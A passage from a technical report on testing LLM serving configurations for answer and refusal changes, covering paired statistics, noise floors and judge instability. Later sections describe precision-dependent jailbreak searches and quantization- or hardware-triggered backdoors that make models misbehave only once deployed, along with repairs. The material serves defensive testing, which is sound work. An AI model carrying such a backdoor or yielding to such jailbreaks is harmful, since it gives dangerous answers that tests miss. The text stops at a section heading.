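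Extreme load needs its own test because it changes several settings at once. Batches reach their largest size, caches fill up, the main servers compress images more and new conversations go to the overflow servers. Requests can also affect one another. Liu and colleagues describe a bug in llama.cpp in which requests running at the same time shared a variable that should have been separate for each request. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) reports failures that corrupted output or let one request interfere with another while the server appeared to work normally. A test that measures only speed and error messages under load would miss these failures, so the team also has to score the answers.

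For the invented service, a reasonable plan would be to test all three served configurations, with extra image questions for the overflow servers and one test at full load. The six-run array becomes useful when engineers want to change the settings, because it may reveal a bad combination before customers use it.

### Choosing the reference configuration

Each of these tests also needs a reference configuration. Engineers usually choose a simple one that processes one request at a time, uses no caches or compression, and runs at the highest precision that fits on the hardware. This leaves fewer places for a fault to occur. Speed matters less than in a live service, but memory can still be a problem. An 8-billion-parameter model's weights take 32 gigabytes in fp32, compared with 16 at 16-bit precision, and some engines do not support fp32.

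A simple configuration can still be wrong, because removing optimisations does not correct a bad prompt template or a mistake in the code for a particular model. If a developer trained a model to run with 4-bit weights, a 16-bit version may be further from what the developer tested.

The results of Pape and colleagues also give no reason to treat the simplest engine as the most accurate. They ranked all six engines on each of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The transformers library had the best average rank, 2.83, but it came first outright in only seven. Its lead over each of the other engines was too small to rule out chance. When the researchers left out either the school maths benchmark or the largest reasoning model, vLLM came first.

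Gu and colleagues use transformers as the reference in *Ekka*, their tool for finding faults in engines, but they run it at two precisions. One run uses the same low precision as the served engine and the other uses full precision, such as fp32. They then compare the results inside the model:

ratio = (distance from served result to full-precision reference) ÷ (distance from low-precision reference to full-precision reference)

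The denominator measures how much error low precision causes in the reference. If that error is 0.02 and the served result is 0.03 away from the full-precision result, the ratio is 1.5 and rounding is a plausible explanation. If the served result is 0.60 away, the ratio is 30 and a programming fault is much more likely. (The formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The method assumes that the reference code is correct, so a mistake there will make a correct served engine look faulty.

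An engineer can look for such mistakes before relying on a reference. The reference's score should be close to the one the model's developer published, if the developer's settings are known. A second engine can serve as another check, though engines often share kernels and so can share mistakes. When the reference and served configurations disagree, the engineer should check both answers against the correct one rather than assume the reference is right.

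A team should also choose its reference before seeing the results. Pape and colleagues warn that choosing an engine after seeing the scores could make a model look better than it is. A team could make the same mistake by trying several references and keeping the one that agrees best with its live service.

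## Comparing two configurations on the same inputs

Once a team has chosen a reference configuration, it can run the same prompts through that and the served configuration and compare the results prompt by prompt. This paired test detects much smaller differences than a comparison of average scores, and it shows engineers which prompts produce different results.

### The procedure

1. **Fix the inputs.** Use the same prompts, template and decoding settings for both configurations, and check that the same tokens reach the model. Decide in advance what counts as a correct answer or a refusal.
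2. **Run the reference twice.** The share of verdicts that change between the two runs is the noise floor.
3. **Run the served configuration** with its real batching, caches and compression.
4. **Count the four outcomes:** correct in both configurations, correct only in the reference, correct only in the served configuration, and wrong in both.
5. **Test whether the flips lean one way**, using McNemar's test.
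6. **Read the flips.** A person compares the two answers to each flipped prompt, preferably without knowing which configuration produced which, and sets aside the cases where only the scoring changed.
7. **Report the direction.** Give the number of flips each way as well as the total.

Step 4 is possible only if the team has saved the verdict on every prompt. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sent the same 100 requests to several forms of a model, but for some forms they saved only the overall refusal rate, so they could not later run a paired test between those forms.

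### A worked example

Suppose a team runs 2,000 questions and gets these counts.

| | Served configuration correct | Served configuration wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference correct | 1,560 | 50 | 1,610 |
| Reference wrong | 22 | 368 | 390 |
| Total | 1,582 | 418 | 2,000 |

Accuracy is 80.5% in the reference and 79.1% in the served configuration, a difference of 1.4 points.

An unpaired test treats the two scores as if each configuration had answered its own random set of 2,000 questions. The standard error, which measures how much the difference typically varies by chance, is then

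√(0.805 × 0.195 ÷ 2,000 + 0.791 × 0.209 ÷ 2,000) = 0.0127, or 1.27 points.

The observed difference is only 1.1 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.27. Two equally good configurations would differ by at least this much about 27% of the time, so the team would have no reason to suspect a fault.

McNemar's test (1947) uses only the 72 flips. If the configurations are equally accurate, each flip is equally likely to go either way, so the team should expect about 36 in each direction. Let b be the number of questions that only the reference got right, and c the number that only the served configuration got right.

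z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c) = (50 − 22) ÷ √72 = 3.30

This gives a p-value of about 0.001, which is roughly the chance of getting at least 50 heads or at least 50 tails in 72 tosses of a fair coin.

The tests give different results because the unpaired test allows for the possibility that one configuration got harder questions by chance. An average score depends heavily on how many hard questions are in the question set. Here both configurations got the same set, so a question that is too hard for the model lowers both scores equally and doesn't affect the difference. Only the flips affect it, and the standard error based on them is √72 ÷ 2,000, or 0.42 points, a third of the unpaired figure.

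Pairing helps less when comparing two different models than when comparing two configurations of the same weights, which usually agree on far more questions. Wang found that on many benchmarks, pairing reduces the standard error by only about 30% for different models, because they disagree on many questions.

Pairing also reduces the required sample size. For an 80% chance of detecting a 1.4-point loss, an unpaired test needs about 12,900 prompts per arm, while a paired test needs about 1,440 if 3.6% of verdicts flip, as in the example.

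In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) applied the test to real optimisations at Amazon. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 benchmark questions, then repeated the run with the attention calculation and its stored results in 8 bits. Accuracy fell by 0.79 points, with about 1,240 answers becoming wrong and 1,040 becoming right (p = 0.00002). An unpaired comparison would have had a standard error of about 0.44 points, too large to be sure of the loss.

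### Choosing a version of the test

With 72 flips, every common version of McNemar's test gives a p-value near 0.001. The choice of version matters more when there are few flips. If seven flips go one way and one goes the other, the formula above gives 0.034, but the exact binomial calculation gives 0.070. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the exact split observed from the two-sided exact p-value, giving 0.039 in this example. In 9,595 simulated settings with no real difference, the mid-p version's false-alarm rate never exceeded 5%, while the exact test was so conservative that it missed many real differences.

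Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided exact test, which detects only losses. This suits a team that only wants to know whether an optimisation made the model worse. For refusals, a two-sided test is usually better, since a configuration that starts refusing harmless requests is also faulty.

Testing several configurations increases the risk of a false alarm. If each test has a 5% risk, a team that tests the three served configurations in the earlier inventory has up to a 15% chance of at least one false alarm. The team can keep the overall risk below 5% by requiring a p-value under 0.017 for each test.

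Pooling results from several benchmarks can also hide a loss on one of them. When Kübler and colleagues stored Llama 3.1 8B's weights in 8 bits, the pooled test found no significant drop (p = 0.21), but a test based on the most significant drop on any single benchmark gave p = 0.014.

Since only the flips count, Kübler and colleagues also suggest removing questions that are unlikely to flip. They ran the original model ten times with random sampling and dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This removed nearly half of a 12,032-question benchmark but kept 86% to 89% of the flips that two quantized versions produced. The shorter set is useful for comparing many similar optimisations but poor for finding bugs, which can also spoil answers to easy questions.

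### Equal scores can hide many flips

As with image compression, a score can stay level while many answers change. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) derives the limits. If both configurations have accuracy α, the share of questions that both answer correctly can range from 2α − 1, or zero if that is negative, up to α. At the example's accuracy of 80.5%, the two configurations could get exactly the same questions right, or differ on as many as 780 of the 2,000.

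Actual cases are less extreme. In *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) quantized the model Teuken-7B to 4 bits and tested it on 1,838 questions about everyday physical situations. Accuracy fell from 68.9% to 68.7%, but the verdict flipped on 4.84% of the questions, or about 89.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) proposed counting flips for this reason, and treated a rate of 5% or more as significant. Kübler and colleagues object to any fixed threshold. An 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B flipped 8.71% of verdicts without losing accuracy, so it would have failed the 5% test. Llama 3.3 70B with an 8-bit attention setting would have passed with only 4.18% flipped, even though its accuracy fell by a statistically significant 0.29 points.

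They conclude that a team should judge degradation by the direction of the flips. This is right for average quality, but balanced flips can still matter. If the model now answers 50 dangerous requests it used to refuse, 50 new refusals elsewhere do not undo the harm.

### The noise floor

Kübler and colleagues ran exactly the same command twice, and 1.31% of the verdicts still differed. When they changed the inference engine, the number of GPUs or the type of GPU, between 2.4% and 2.8% of the verdicts differed. None of these changes should affect the answers in exact arithmetic, and none significantly reduced accuracy.

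At a rate of 1.31%, a rerun of 2,000 questions would produce about 26 flips, so perhaps a third of the 72 in the example are unrelated to the served configuration. McNemar's test is still valid because random flips go both ways about equally often. They make a real loss harder to detect but rarely look like one.

The noise floor matters more when an engineer wants to know which prompts fail in only one configuration. A single differing result is weak evidence, so the engineer should rerun each prompt whose result differed, say ten times in each configuration. If the served configuration fails every time and the reference never does, the configuration is very likely the cause. If both fail about half the time, the prompt is unstable in both. The team should also run all the prompts twice in the served configuration, because its answers may vary with load even when a reference that handles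 one request at a time repeats its answers perfectly.

Refusals can be noisier. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that between 1.0% and 4.3% of refusal verdicts flipped when they repeated a run with greedy decoding, although the flips nearly cancelled out. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts five times each on four models, also with greedy decoding. Depending on the model, between 4.9% and 12.0% of the prompts got more than one label across the five runs. These rates are higher partly because five runs have more chances to differ than two, and partly because Larsen used three labels (refused, partly complied and complied).

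### Flips that come from the scoring

Some flips occur only in the scoring. Many safety tests use a judge, a second language model that labels each answer as a refusal or not, and its labels can vary even when the answer stays the same. For 154 of the prompts in Larsen's study, Qwen 2.5 7B gave exactly the same answer in all five greedy runs, but the judge gave mixed labels on nine of them. The judge alone therefore caused the instability in at least nine of that model's 81 unstable prompts.

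A team can prevent this error by scoring each distinct answer once and reusing the label for identical answers. Setting the judge's temperature to zero should also help, since Larsen had left it at the default of 1.0.

The choice of labels also affects the number of flips. Across all of Larsen's temperature settings, 24.9% of prompts changed label with three labels. Counting partial compliance as compliance lowered this to 17.8%, and counting it as refusal lowered it to 11.4%. A team that picks its labels after seeing the results could therefore more than halve its flip rate without changing the model.

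A reviewer who reads the flips by hand can remove false ones but cannot find those the scorer missed. If a judge labels both configurations' answers as refusals when one contains instructions for making a weapon, the prompt is not listed as a flip. The reviewer should therefore also read a random sample of prompts where the text changed but the verdict did not.

### What a null result allows

A confidence interval for the difference between two configurations is more informative than a p-value alone, because a p-value above 0.05 does not show that they are equally good. In the example, the 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from about 0.6 to 2.2 points. If the 72 flips had split evenly, the interval would have run from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 0.8, so a loss of half a point would still have been possible.

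If the team finds no failures in n independent prompts, it can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. This is because, if each prompt fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n. *Missing data as data* attributes this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

| Prompts with no failures | Upper 95% bound on the failure rate |
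|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1,900 | 0.16% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

In the invented example at the start of this report, the company's model refused all 2,000 dangerous requests. Even if the tests had run in the served configuration, the company could have ruled out only failure rates above 0.15%. A service that receives a million dangerous requests a month could still answer up to 1,500 of them.

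The prompts must also represent the requests the claim covers, and only prompts that reach a configuration count towards its bound. If 60 of the 2,000 prompts reach the overflow servers, the bound for those servers is 5%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* applies the same rule to drug trials and adds that investigators should ask how thoroughly anyone looked for harmful events. Likewise, if a scorer misses half of the harmful answers, the bound roughly doubles.

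### Refusals under batching

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) combines four experiments on how often batching changes whether a model refuses.

The first used three models with 1 to 3 billion weights and greedy decoding, and varied the batch size from 1 to 32. The safety prompts included dangerous requests, jailbreaks and questions that invite biased answers. Capability prompts on knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness served as a control, since batching might change all kinds of answers equally. Under automated scoring, 0.51% of safety results and 0.14% of capability results flipped, which suggests that batching affects safety more.

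One reviewer then read 63 of the apparent flips and judged only 17 real. The other 46 were scoring artefacts, such as refusals worded differently. This lowered the estimated rate to about 0.16%, which is hardly above the capability rate. Kadadekar gives no corrected capability figure, so the size of any remaining gap is unknown.

Across the 15 models in the second experiment, safety answers showed no general tendency to flip more often than capability answers. The ratio of safety to capability flips was 0.94. Safety flip rates ranged from zero to 2.39% across models, and the safety training method did not explain the variation. In 159 cases the answer changed from compliance to refusal, and in 81 it changed from refusal to compliance. Those counts came from automatic phrase matching without manual review, so many of the flips may not be real.

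Models whose text changed more often under batching also had more safety flips (a correlation of 0.91). Some correlation was inevitable, because a safety verdict normally changes only if the text does. Counting changed texts is still an easy first check for teams, because it doesn't require a judge.

The third experiment tested whether it matters which other requests are in the batch. It found no overall effect, but it could not reliably detect a change smaller than 4.7 percentage points, about 30 times the corrected rate in the first experiment. In only 22.1% of cases could Kadadekar confirm that the requests had shared a batch. If the requests ran separately in the other cases, batching would have had to change refusals by about 21 percentage points in the confirmed cases for the test to detect it reliably.

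Of the 31 flips in that experiment, 28 went in the unsafe direction. Such a split would almost never occur if both directions were equally likely and the flips were independent, but the flips come from three related conditions. If the same few prompts flipped in each condition, there are fewer than 31 independent cases. The result justifies a larger test, but Kadadekar does not consider it strong enough to justify changing how a service groups requests.

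To test the cause, Kadadekar's last experiment reran 55 prompts that had appeared to flip in the first experiment. The prompts ran on one type of GPU, first with vLLM's standard kernels and then with its batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order at every batch size. The standard kernels produced 22 flips, while the batch-invariant ones produced none and left every text unchanged.

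This is strong evidence that the kernels caused those 22 flips, because nothing else changed. It is weak evidence of how common such flips are, since the experiment included only prompts that had already looked unstable. Even among these, 33 did not flip again with the standard kernels. The experiment also covered only one version of vLLM and the same three small models. None of the four experiments tested very large models or random sampling.

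Batching rarely changed a refusal in the models tested. Kadadekar recommends first checking quantization, which had much larger effects, and then testing refusals with the batch setting and kernels that the service uses.

### Choosing what to compare

**Final verdicts** are the best outcome for deciding whether to release a configuration, because they measure whether users get acceptable answers. The verdicts have to concern the behaviour at risk. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared general quality with refusals for six models at various levels of quantization. In nine cases, quality fell by less than two points or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. A 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B had the largest fall in refusals, but its answers scored 8.5 points higher on similarity to reference texts, so a team that tested only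 quality would have approved it.

**Graded scores** suit tasks with partial credit, such as summaries. They also suit services that sample at random, where the score is the share of acceptable answers over repeated runs. McNemar's test needs yes-or-no verdicts, so Kübler and colleagues recommend a permutation test for graded scores. In the paired version, a program swaps the two configurations' scores on a random selection of prompts and recalculates the average difference, repeating this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of repetitions with a difference at least as large as the observed one. Converting the scores to passes and fails would allow McNemar's test but discard information.

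Comparing token probabilities doesn't require a judge and can reveal changes too small to alter a verdict. The team generates an answer in the reference configuration, runs that same text through both configurations so that the positions stay comparable, and compares the probabilities at each position.

One measure is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If three tokens have probabilities of 49%, 44% and 7% in one configuration and 45%, 48% and 7% in the other, total variation is (4 + 4 + 0) ÷ 2, or 4%. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) measured total variation for 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. The share of positions where the top token changed was typically 1.05 times the average total variation, so an average of 2% typically means that the top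 token changes at about 2% of positions. The ratio was lower on computer code for two of the models.

Many reports instead use KL divergence, the average log ratio of the two probabilities, weighted by the reference's probabilities. It is harder to interpret because the number of changed tokens grows with its square root. Suppose the divergence is 0.04 at every token of one text, while in another it is 0.4 at one token in ten and zero elsewhere. Both texts average 0.04, but the average square root is 0.20 in the first and 0.063 in the second, so the second should have about a third as many changed tokens. In Felicio's comparisons of pairs of compressed models across different models or texts, KL divergence ranked 11% of the pairs in the wrong order, compared with 1% for total variation.

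Neither measure shows whether an answer got better or worse. In the Teuken example, total variation was 56% where the answer begins, yet fewer than 5% of the verdicts flipped. Much of the probability may have moved between tokens that didn't affect the choice of answer. Felicio found that the two top tokens had identical bf16 scores at about 1% of steps in a typical case, so some changes in the top token only reflect how the engine breaks ties.

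Token probabilities are most useful when two configurations are supposed to give the same results, for example before and after a kernel upgrade. An unexpected jump in the difference between their probabilities is a reason to investigate even if every verdict is unchanged. Token probabilities are less useful for failures that build up over a long conversation, because feeding both configurations the reference configuration's text corrects the served configuration's mistakes at every step. To find these failures, the team has to let each configuration write its own answers and compare the verdicts.

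## Searching for inputs and models that fail in only one configuration

A paired test finds only the failures that its prompts trigger. If one prompt in a million fails in the served configuration, a set of 2,000 has a 0.2% chance of including such a prompt. A low failure rate also gives little protection against someone searching for inputs that fail. In the compiler experiments described earlier, random images produced no changed labels, while a directed search produced changed labels for 31 of 100 models.

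### How a search works

Differential testing runs two programs that should behave alike on the same input and compares their outputs. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer, because a disagreement shows that something needs checking. Here the two programs are the same model weights run in two configurations. To find inputs on which they disagree, a search repeatedly makes a small change to the input and checks whether the change brought the configurations closer to disagreeing.

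Some disagreements are harmless. *CornerCase* (2026) applies differential testing to network protocol software, where some differences come from setup mistakes and others from specifications that allow both behaviours. Its pipeline has a language model explain each disagreement and rate from 0 to 10 how likely it is to be a real bug, so that people can read the most likely ones first. Harmless differences are even more common when testing language models, because a good answer can be worded in many ways. The search therefore needs a rule for which differences count as failures.

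### Refusals that depend on precision

*Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents PrecisionDiff, a testing tool that searches for prompts that a model refuses at one numerical precision and answers at another. The tool adds text to a harmful request, then adjusts that text to push two copies of the model, run at different precisions, towards opposite responses.

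The researchers used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, and allowed up to 500 search steps for each. They used greedy decoding and varied only the precision. When both copies ran at the same precision, their outputs were bit-for-bit identical, so the noise floor was zero. The table shows the share of requests for which the search succeeded. Int16 and int8 are 16-bit and 8-bit integer formats.

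| Model | bf16 refuses, fp16 complies | bf16 refuses, int16 complies | int16 refuses, int8 complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guanaco 7B | 78.0% | 84.0% | 100.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 68.0% | 64.0% | 98.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 96.0% | 94.0% | 100.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 94.0% | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| Average | 84.0% | 83.4% | 99.5% |

The int8 search was also faster, with an average of 21 steps per success compared with 63 for bf16 against fp16.

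The search can find prompts that fail only in fp16 and prompts that fail only in bf16, so these figures don't show that fp16 is less safe. In a shorter search of 200 steps, the average success rate was 73.5% when fp16 had to be the copy that complied and 64.5% when bf16 did. For Llama 2, it was slightly easier to find prompts where bf16 complied. A company that switched formats would exchange one set of failing prompts for another.

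The researchers also compared PrecisionDiff with more general searches, again with 200 steps.

| Search method | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 2% | 0% |
| Fuzzing, which makes many random changes to an input | 8% | 0% |
| Genetic algorithm, which combines the best inputs so far | 8% | 0% |
| GCG, a standard jailbreak search, run on the fp16 copy only | 50% | 8% |
| PrecisionDiff | 72% | 68% |

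GCG searches for prompts that make one copy of the model comply, so it finds differences between the copies only by chance. A prompt that works well usually works at both precisions.

Fuzzing alone would have found nothing on Llama 2, even though prompts that produced different results in the two formats existed for at least 68% of the requests. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that no such prompts exist, unless the same search has succeeded in a similar case. A team can first test its search on two configurations that it knows behave differently.

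### Whether users will meet such prompts

The 84% measures how often the search could construct a suitable prompt. Each query needed its own specially constructed text, which brought the model so close to a tie between refusing and complying that rounding could change the outcome. Wang and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that more than two-thirds of harmful queries can get past a model's safety training "solely by changing inference precision".

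The verdict depends on the first sentence of the reply, so a reply that begins by agreeing but contains nothing useful counts as harmful, and one that begins with a refusal but then gives instructions counts as safe. The actual number of harmful answers could therefore be higher or lower than the number counted.

All four models in the main experiment are small and date from 2023. The researchers also tested the newer Llama 3 8B, but only with random sampling. The search succeeded for 96% to 100% of requests on that model, though one random draw is weaker evidence than a greedy answer because another draw may give a different result. Some of the finer comparisons use very few prompts. Success ranged from 93% for cybercrime to 68% for illegal substances, but only nine of the 50 requests were about cybercrime and only four were about illegal substances.

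Ordinary users don't type text that a program has optimised over dozens of steps. Random search, which is closer to what users might type by chance, separated the formats for one request in 50 on Vicuna and none on Llama 2, with many attempts at each. For small rounding differences, Kadadekar's estimate that batching changed about 0.16% of safety results is a better guide to what users will encounter. But for heavier quantization, Kadadekar's other study found large falls in refusals without any search.

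A jailbreak that works at only one precision helps an attacker by hiding the failure. If the company's service runs in fp16 and an engineer replays the prompt on a bf16 test machine, the engineer sees only a refusal. Replaying reported jailbreaks in the configuration that produced them removes this advantage. For an attacker who only wants an answer, a jailbreak that works at both precisions is just as useful.

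### Models altered before release

An attacker can also change the weights. Several groups have shown that a model can behave well at full precision and misbehave once quantized. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) tested altered models that translate military messages from English into Ukrainian. They found that the models confused friend and enemy in none of the sentences at 16 bits, and in up to 85% of them after quantization. The sentences were synthetic, so the effect may be weaker with real messages.

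The problem also affects people who run models at home. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues demonstrated it for GGUF, the family of file formats that Ollama and llama.cpp use.

A model can also be altered so that its output depends on the hardware. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, altered image classifiers so that they labelled a chosen image differently on different NVIDIA GPUs. This worked in at least 94% of attempts for every pair of GPU setups that didn't compute identical results. The altered models typically kept 99.8% of their original performance, so an accuracy test would not have raised suspicion. For two of the three classifiers, the method worked even between a whole A100 and a partition of one, so an inventory of configurations should record how each GPU is partitioned.

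Mathematical verification may also miss these failures if the proof assumes exact arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes networks whose accuracy collapses at one precision but not at another. Three of the hidden behaviours it describes also became active in at least one of eight environments that differed in factors such as hardware and batch size.

### Testing the file that will be served

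The most direct defence is to run the safety tests on the exact model file that will be deployed, in the same engine and on the same hardware. A pass on one quantized version doesn't show that another is safe. Dardini and colleagues found that whether the hidden behaviour survived depended on the quantization method and the model, and that the number of bits alone did not predict it.

A small test would have caught many of the altered language models in these studies, because they misbehaved on ordinary prompts. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) tested four models that had been altered by three published methods. After quantization, the models inserted a brand name into their answers, refused harmless requests or complied with dangerous ones. The lowest rate of misbehaviour, averaged over three quantization formats, was about 11%. At that rate, 50 suitable prompts would have a 99.7% chance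 of triggering the behaviour at least once.

The tester still has to notice the failure. A test of dangerous requests would not reveal that a model inserts advertisements into recipes. It therefore helps to run a few hundred everyday prompts through the full-precision and quantized versions and read the answers that differ most, without deciding beforehand what to look for.

Some altered models would pass even this test. The image classifiers in *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (Yang, Tsai and Yu, 2026) show the altered behaviour only when the model is quantized and the image contains a particular pattern, so their outputs on ordinary images look normal at any precision. The hardware-activated behaviour affects only a few chosen images. Möller and colleagues got it to work more than half the time with up to four images per model, and a tester has almost no chance of picking those images.

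Changing the configuration does not reliably remove hardware-activated behaviour. The behaviour survived a change of batch size almost always in some cases and almost never in others. When 32-bit models ran partly at lower precision, it remained in 10% to 25% of cases. Brief further training on clean data worked much better. After one update, the behaviour remained in 6.0% of cases for one type of classifier and under 0.4% for the other two, and after three it remained in under 1% for all of them. Further training is less certain to help with quantized language models, since Seo and colleagues cite an attack whose effect persists after it. Further training also produces new weights, which need their own tests.

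### Repairing a suspect model

Several methods published in 2026 try to remove quantization-activated behaviour without knowing what it is. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) presents one for image models and notes that most methods cannot detect such behaviour before compression. The methods for language models mostly skip detection and either change how the model is quantized or correct the quantized model afterwards.

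QVec, the method of Yang and colleagues, pushes each weight slightly in the direction opposite to its rounding error before quantizing. If W is the original weight and Q(W) its quantized value, the new weight is

W′ = W − α(Q(W) − W)

where α sets the strength. Suppose the quantized format can hold only multiples of 0.1. A weight of 0.34 normally rounds to 0.3, an error of −0.04. With α = 0.3, QVec raises the weight to 0.352, which rounds to 0.4 instead. A weight of 0.32 becomes 0.326 and still rounds to 0.3. If the rounding errors are spread evenly, about 23% of weights end up at a different value. This can break a behaviour that depends on exactly how the weights round, but it also makes the quantized model less accurate.

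In Yang and colleagues' tests on Gemma 2B, an altered model inserted a target keyword into 80% to 93% of its answers after quantization. QVec reduced this to 0.07%, the same as at full precision. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about one point in two formats and by seven in the third. QVec was less effective against unnecessary refusals. In one 4-bit format, it lowered the refusal rate from 60.7% to 10.3%, while adding random noise to the weights lowered it to 3.7%.

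ReQOR corrects the quantized model instead. It runs 50 ordinary prompts through the model and computes the output of each linear module, a step that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, with both the quantized and the original weights. It uses the same input for both so that the difference excludes errors from earlier modules. ReQOR then finds the directions in which the outputs differ most and adds a small correction that restores the original output along them.

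In three test cases, restoring the 32 largest directions eliminated the bad behaviour, but when 32 random directions were restored instead, it still occurred at rates of 12%, 64% and 85%.

Seo and colleagues compared ReQOR with QVec, random noise and two other repairs, QuantGuard and FlipGuard. QuantGuard optimises whether each weight rounds up or down, and FlipGuard modifies the weights with the largest rounding errors. The first two columns below show their average results for four models with roughly 1.5 to 3 billion weights. The last column shows results for a fourth, quite different attack, tested in eight other cases.

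| Version of the altered model | Bad behaviour, three attacks | Change in MMLU (points) | Bad behaviour, fourth attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before quantization | 1.4% | +2.5 | 0.0% |
| Quantized, no repair | 53.4% | 0 | 68.2% |
| Random noise | 1.0% | −0.7 | 58.7% |
| QVec | 0.9% | −6.9 | 65.6% |
| QuantGuard | 2.3% | +0.3 | 69.4% |
| FlipGuard | 6.7% | −1.9 | – |
| ReQOR, 32 directions | 1.7% | +1.3 | 6.9% |
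| ReQOR, all directions | 0.9% | +2.2 | 0.3% |

Against the first three attacks, random noise did about as well as the best methods, but only at the right strength. With a tenth as much noise, the bad behaviour still occurred at rates of up to 47.6%, and ten times as much noise severely damaged the model. A defender who doesn't know what the hidden behaviour is can't easily tell which strength is enough. QVec and FlipGuard have a similar problem. Seo and colleagues ran both at fixed settings taken from earlier studies, which may partly explain why QVec reduced accuracy more here than in most of its developers' own tests.

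Some failures also don't show up in the averages. QuantGuard left one altered version of Gemma complying with 63% of dangerous requests, and the full version of ReQOR left one Qwen model refusing 11% of harmless ones.

Every method except ReQOR left most of the bad behaviour in place against the fourth attack, so it is risky to judge a repair by the attacks it was built for. ReQOR may have a similar weakness. Seo and colleagues did not test it against an attack designed to evade it, and the earlier defence for compressed images looked much weaker once attackers adapted to it.

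The full repair also raises the average size of a quantized model from 2.81 to 4.90 gigabytes, about what the unquantized 16-bit model would need. Someone with that much memory could run the 16-bit model instead, after testing it. With the 32-direction version of the repair, the quantized model needs only 2.90 gigabytes.

QVec and ReQOR assume that the model behaves well at full precision and that the person repairing it has the full-precision weights. Neither removes a backdoor that is active before quantization. Yang and colleagues also assume that the quantization software is not malicious and rounds predictably.

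### When users quantize a model themselves

A developer can test the quantized files it publishes, but not every version that other people make. Many users download a file that a third party quantized, and a digital signature on the developer's original weights doesn't cover it. The third party can sign the new file, but that only proves who published it, not that it came from the original weights without tampering.

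Rebuilding the file would be a stronger check. If someone else quantizes the same weights with the same settings and gets a bit-identical file, the third party did not tamper with it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF collections on Hugging Face. None recorded enough information for this check, partly because the format has no field for the compiler and processor settings that affect rounding. For 50 of them, the original weights or the data used to tune the quantization were also unavailable.

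The missing information can often be recovered. For four of the collections, Liu and Tsai worked out two settings the publishers had left out, and could then rebuild seven of eight files exactly on x86 processors and five of eight on Arm. They also found a compiler setting that produced identical files on every platform they tried, with almost no loss of quality. If publishers used it and recorded their other settings, outsiders could check many more files.

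However, an exact match proves only that nobody tampered with the quantization. If someone altered the original weights, quantizing them correctly reproduces the hidden behaviour and the check passes. Users who quantize a model themselves know that nobody tampered with the conversion, but they still need to test the result because the conversion could activate hidden behaviour. The repair methods require the full-precision weights, so they cannot help someone who has only the quantized file.

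The safest choice for most users is a quantized file that the original developer has published and tested, with a matching fingerprint. Users who need another version can at least test it with everyday prompts and a few dangerous requests before relying on it.

### Dividing the effort

An auditor should usually start with typical inputs, because they show how often users will encounter a failure. Each served configuration should get a paired test with enough prompts to usefully bound the failure rate. If the weights came from an outside source, the auditor should also check where they originated and test the exact served file on a wider range of everyday prompts.

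Rechecking close decisions extends this to live traffic with little extra computation. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) tested the method on text classifiers, whose labels sometimes changed with the way the service processed a request. Recomputing only the decisions where the top label had a small lead, in one fixed configuration, caught 95% of 375 changed labels while repeating 7% of the work, but the thresholds for a small lead were fitted to the same data. With thresholds chosen on separate data, the method caught all 44 changes and repeated 22% of the work. A chatbot makes hundreds of close decisions in a long answer, so an auditor might check only the first few tokens, which often determine whether the model refuses. Rechecking won't find failures where the wrong output has a large lead, as it may when someone has altered the weights.

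A directed search is worth running when a single success could do serious harm and attackers have a reason to look for one. In the invented service from earlier, the best place to start would be dangerous requests on the overflow servers, which use 8-bit weights while the reference uses 16-bit weights. At the speed Wang and colleagues measured, 200 steps take about 33 minutes per request on two GPUs, so 50 requests would take up to 28 hours. Before counting a success, the auditor should rerun the prompt, as with any other flip, and read the whole answer.

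The auditor should report results from typical prompts separately from results of a search for failures. Finding no failures in 1,000 typical prompts helps estimate how often users will encounter one. A search that succeeds for 34 of 50 requests shows only that prompts that cause failures exist and can be found with that much effort. Frequent failures on typical prompts are a reason to stop a release. If only the search finds failures, the decision depends on how much harm one bad answer could do and whether an attacker could get the same answer more easily with an ordinary jailbreak.

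## Tracing a failure to its cause and confirming the repair

Once engineers have a request that fails in the served configuration and succeeds in the reference, they need to find out which part of the service is responsible. The cheapest checks should come first:

1. Save the full configuration together with the failing request.
2. Reproduce the failure.
3. Rule out differences in the prompt and the decoding settings.
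4. Switch settings off, one at a time or by halves.
5. Compare the numbers inside the model, layer by layer.

### Capturing and reproducing the failure

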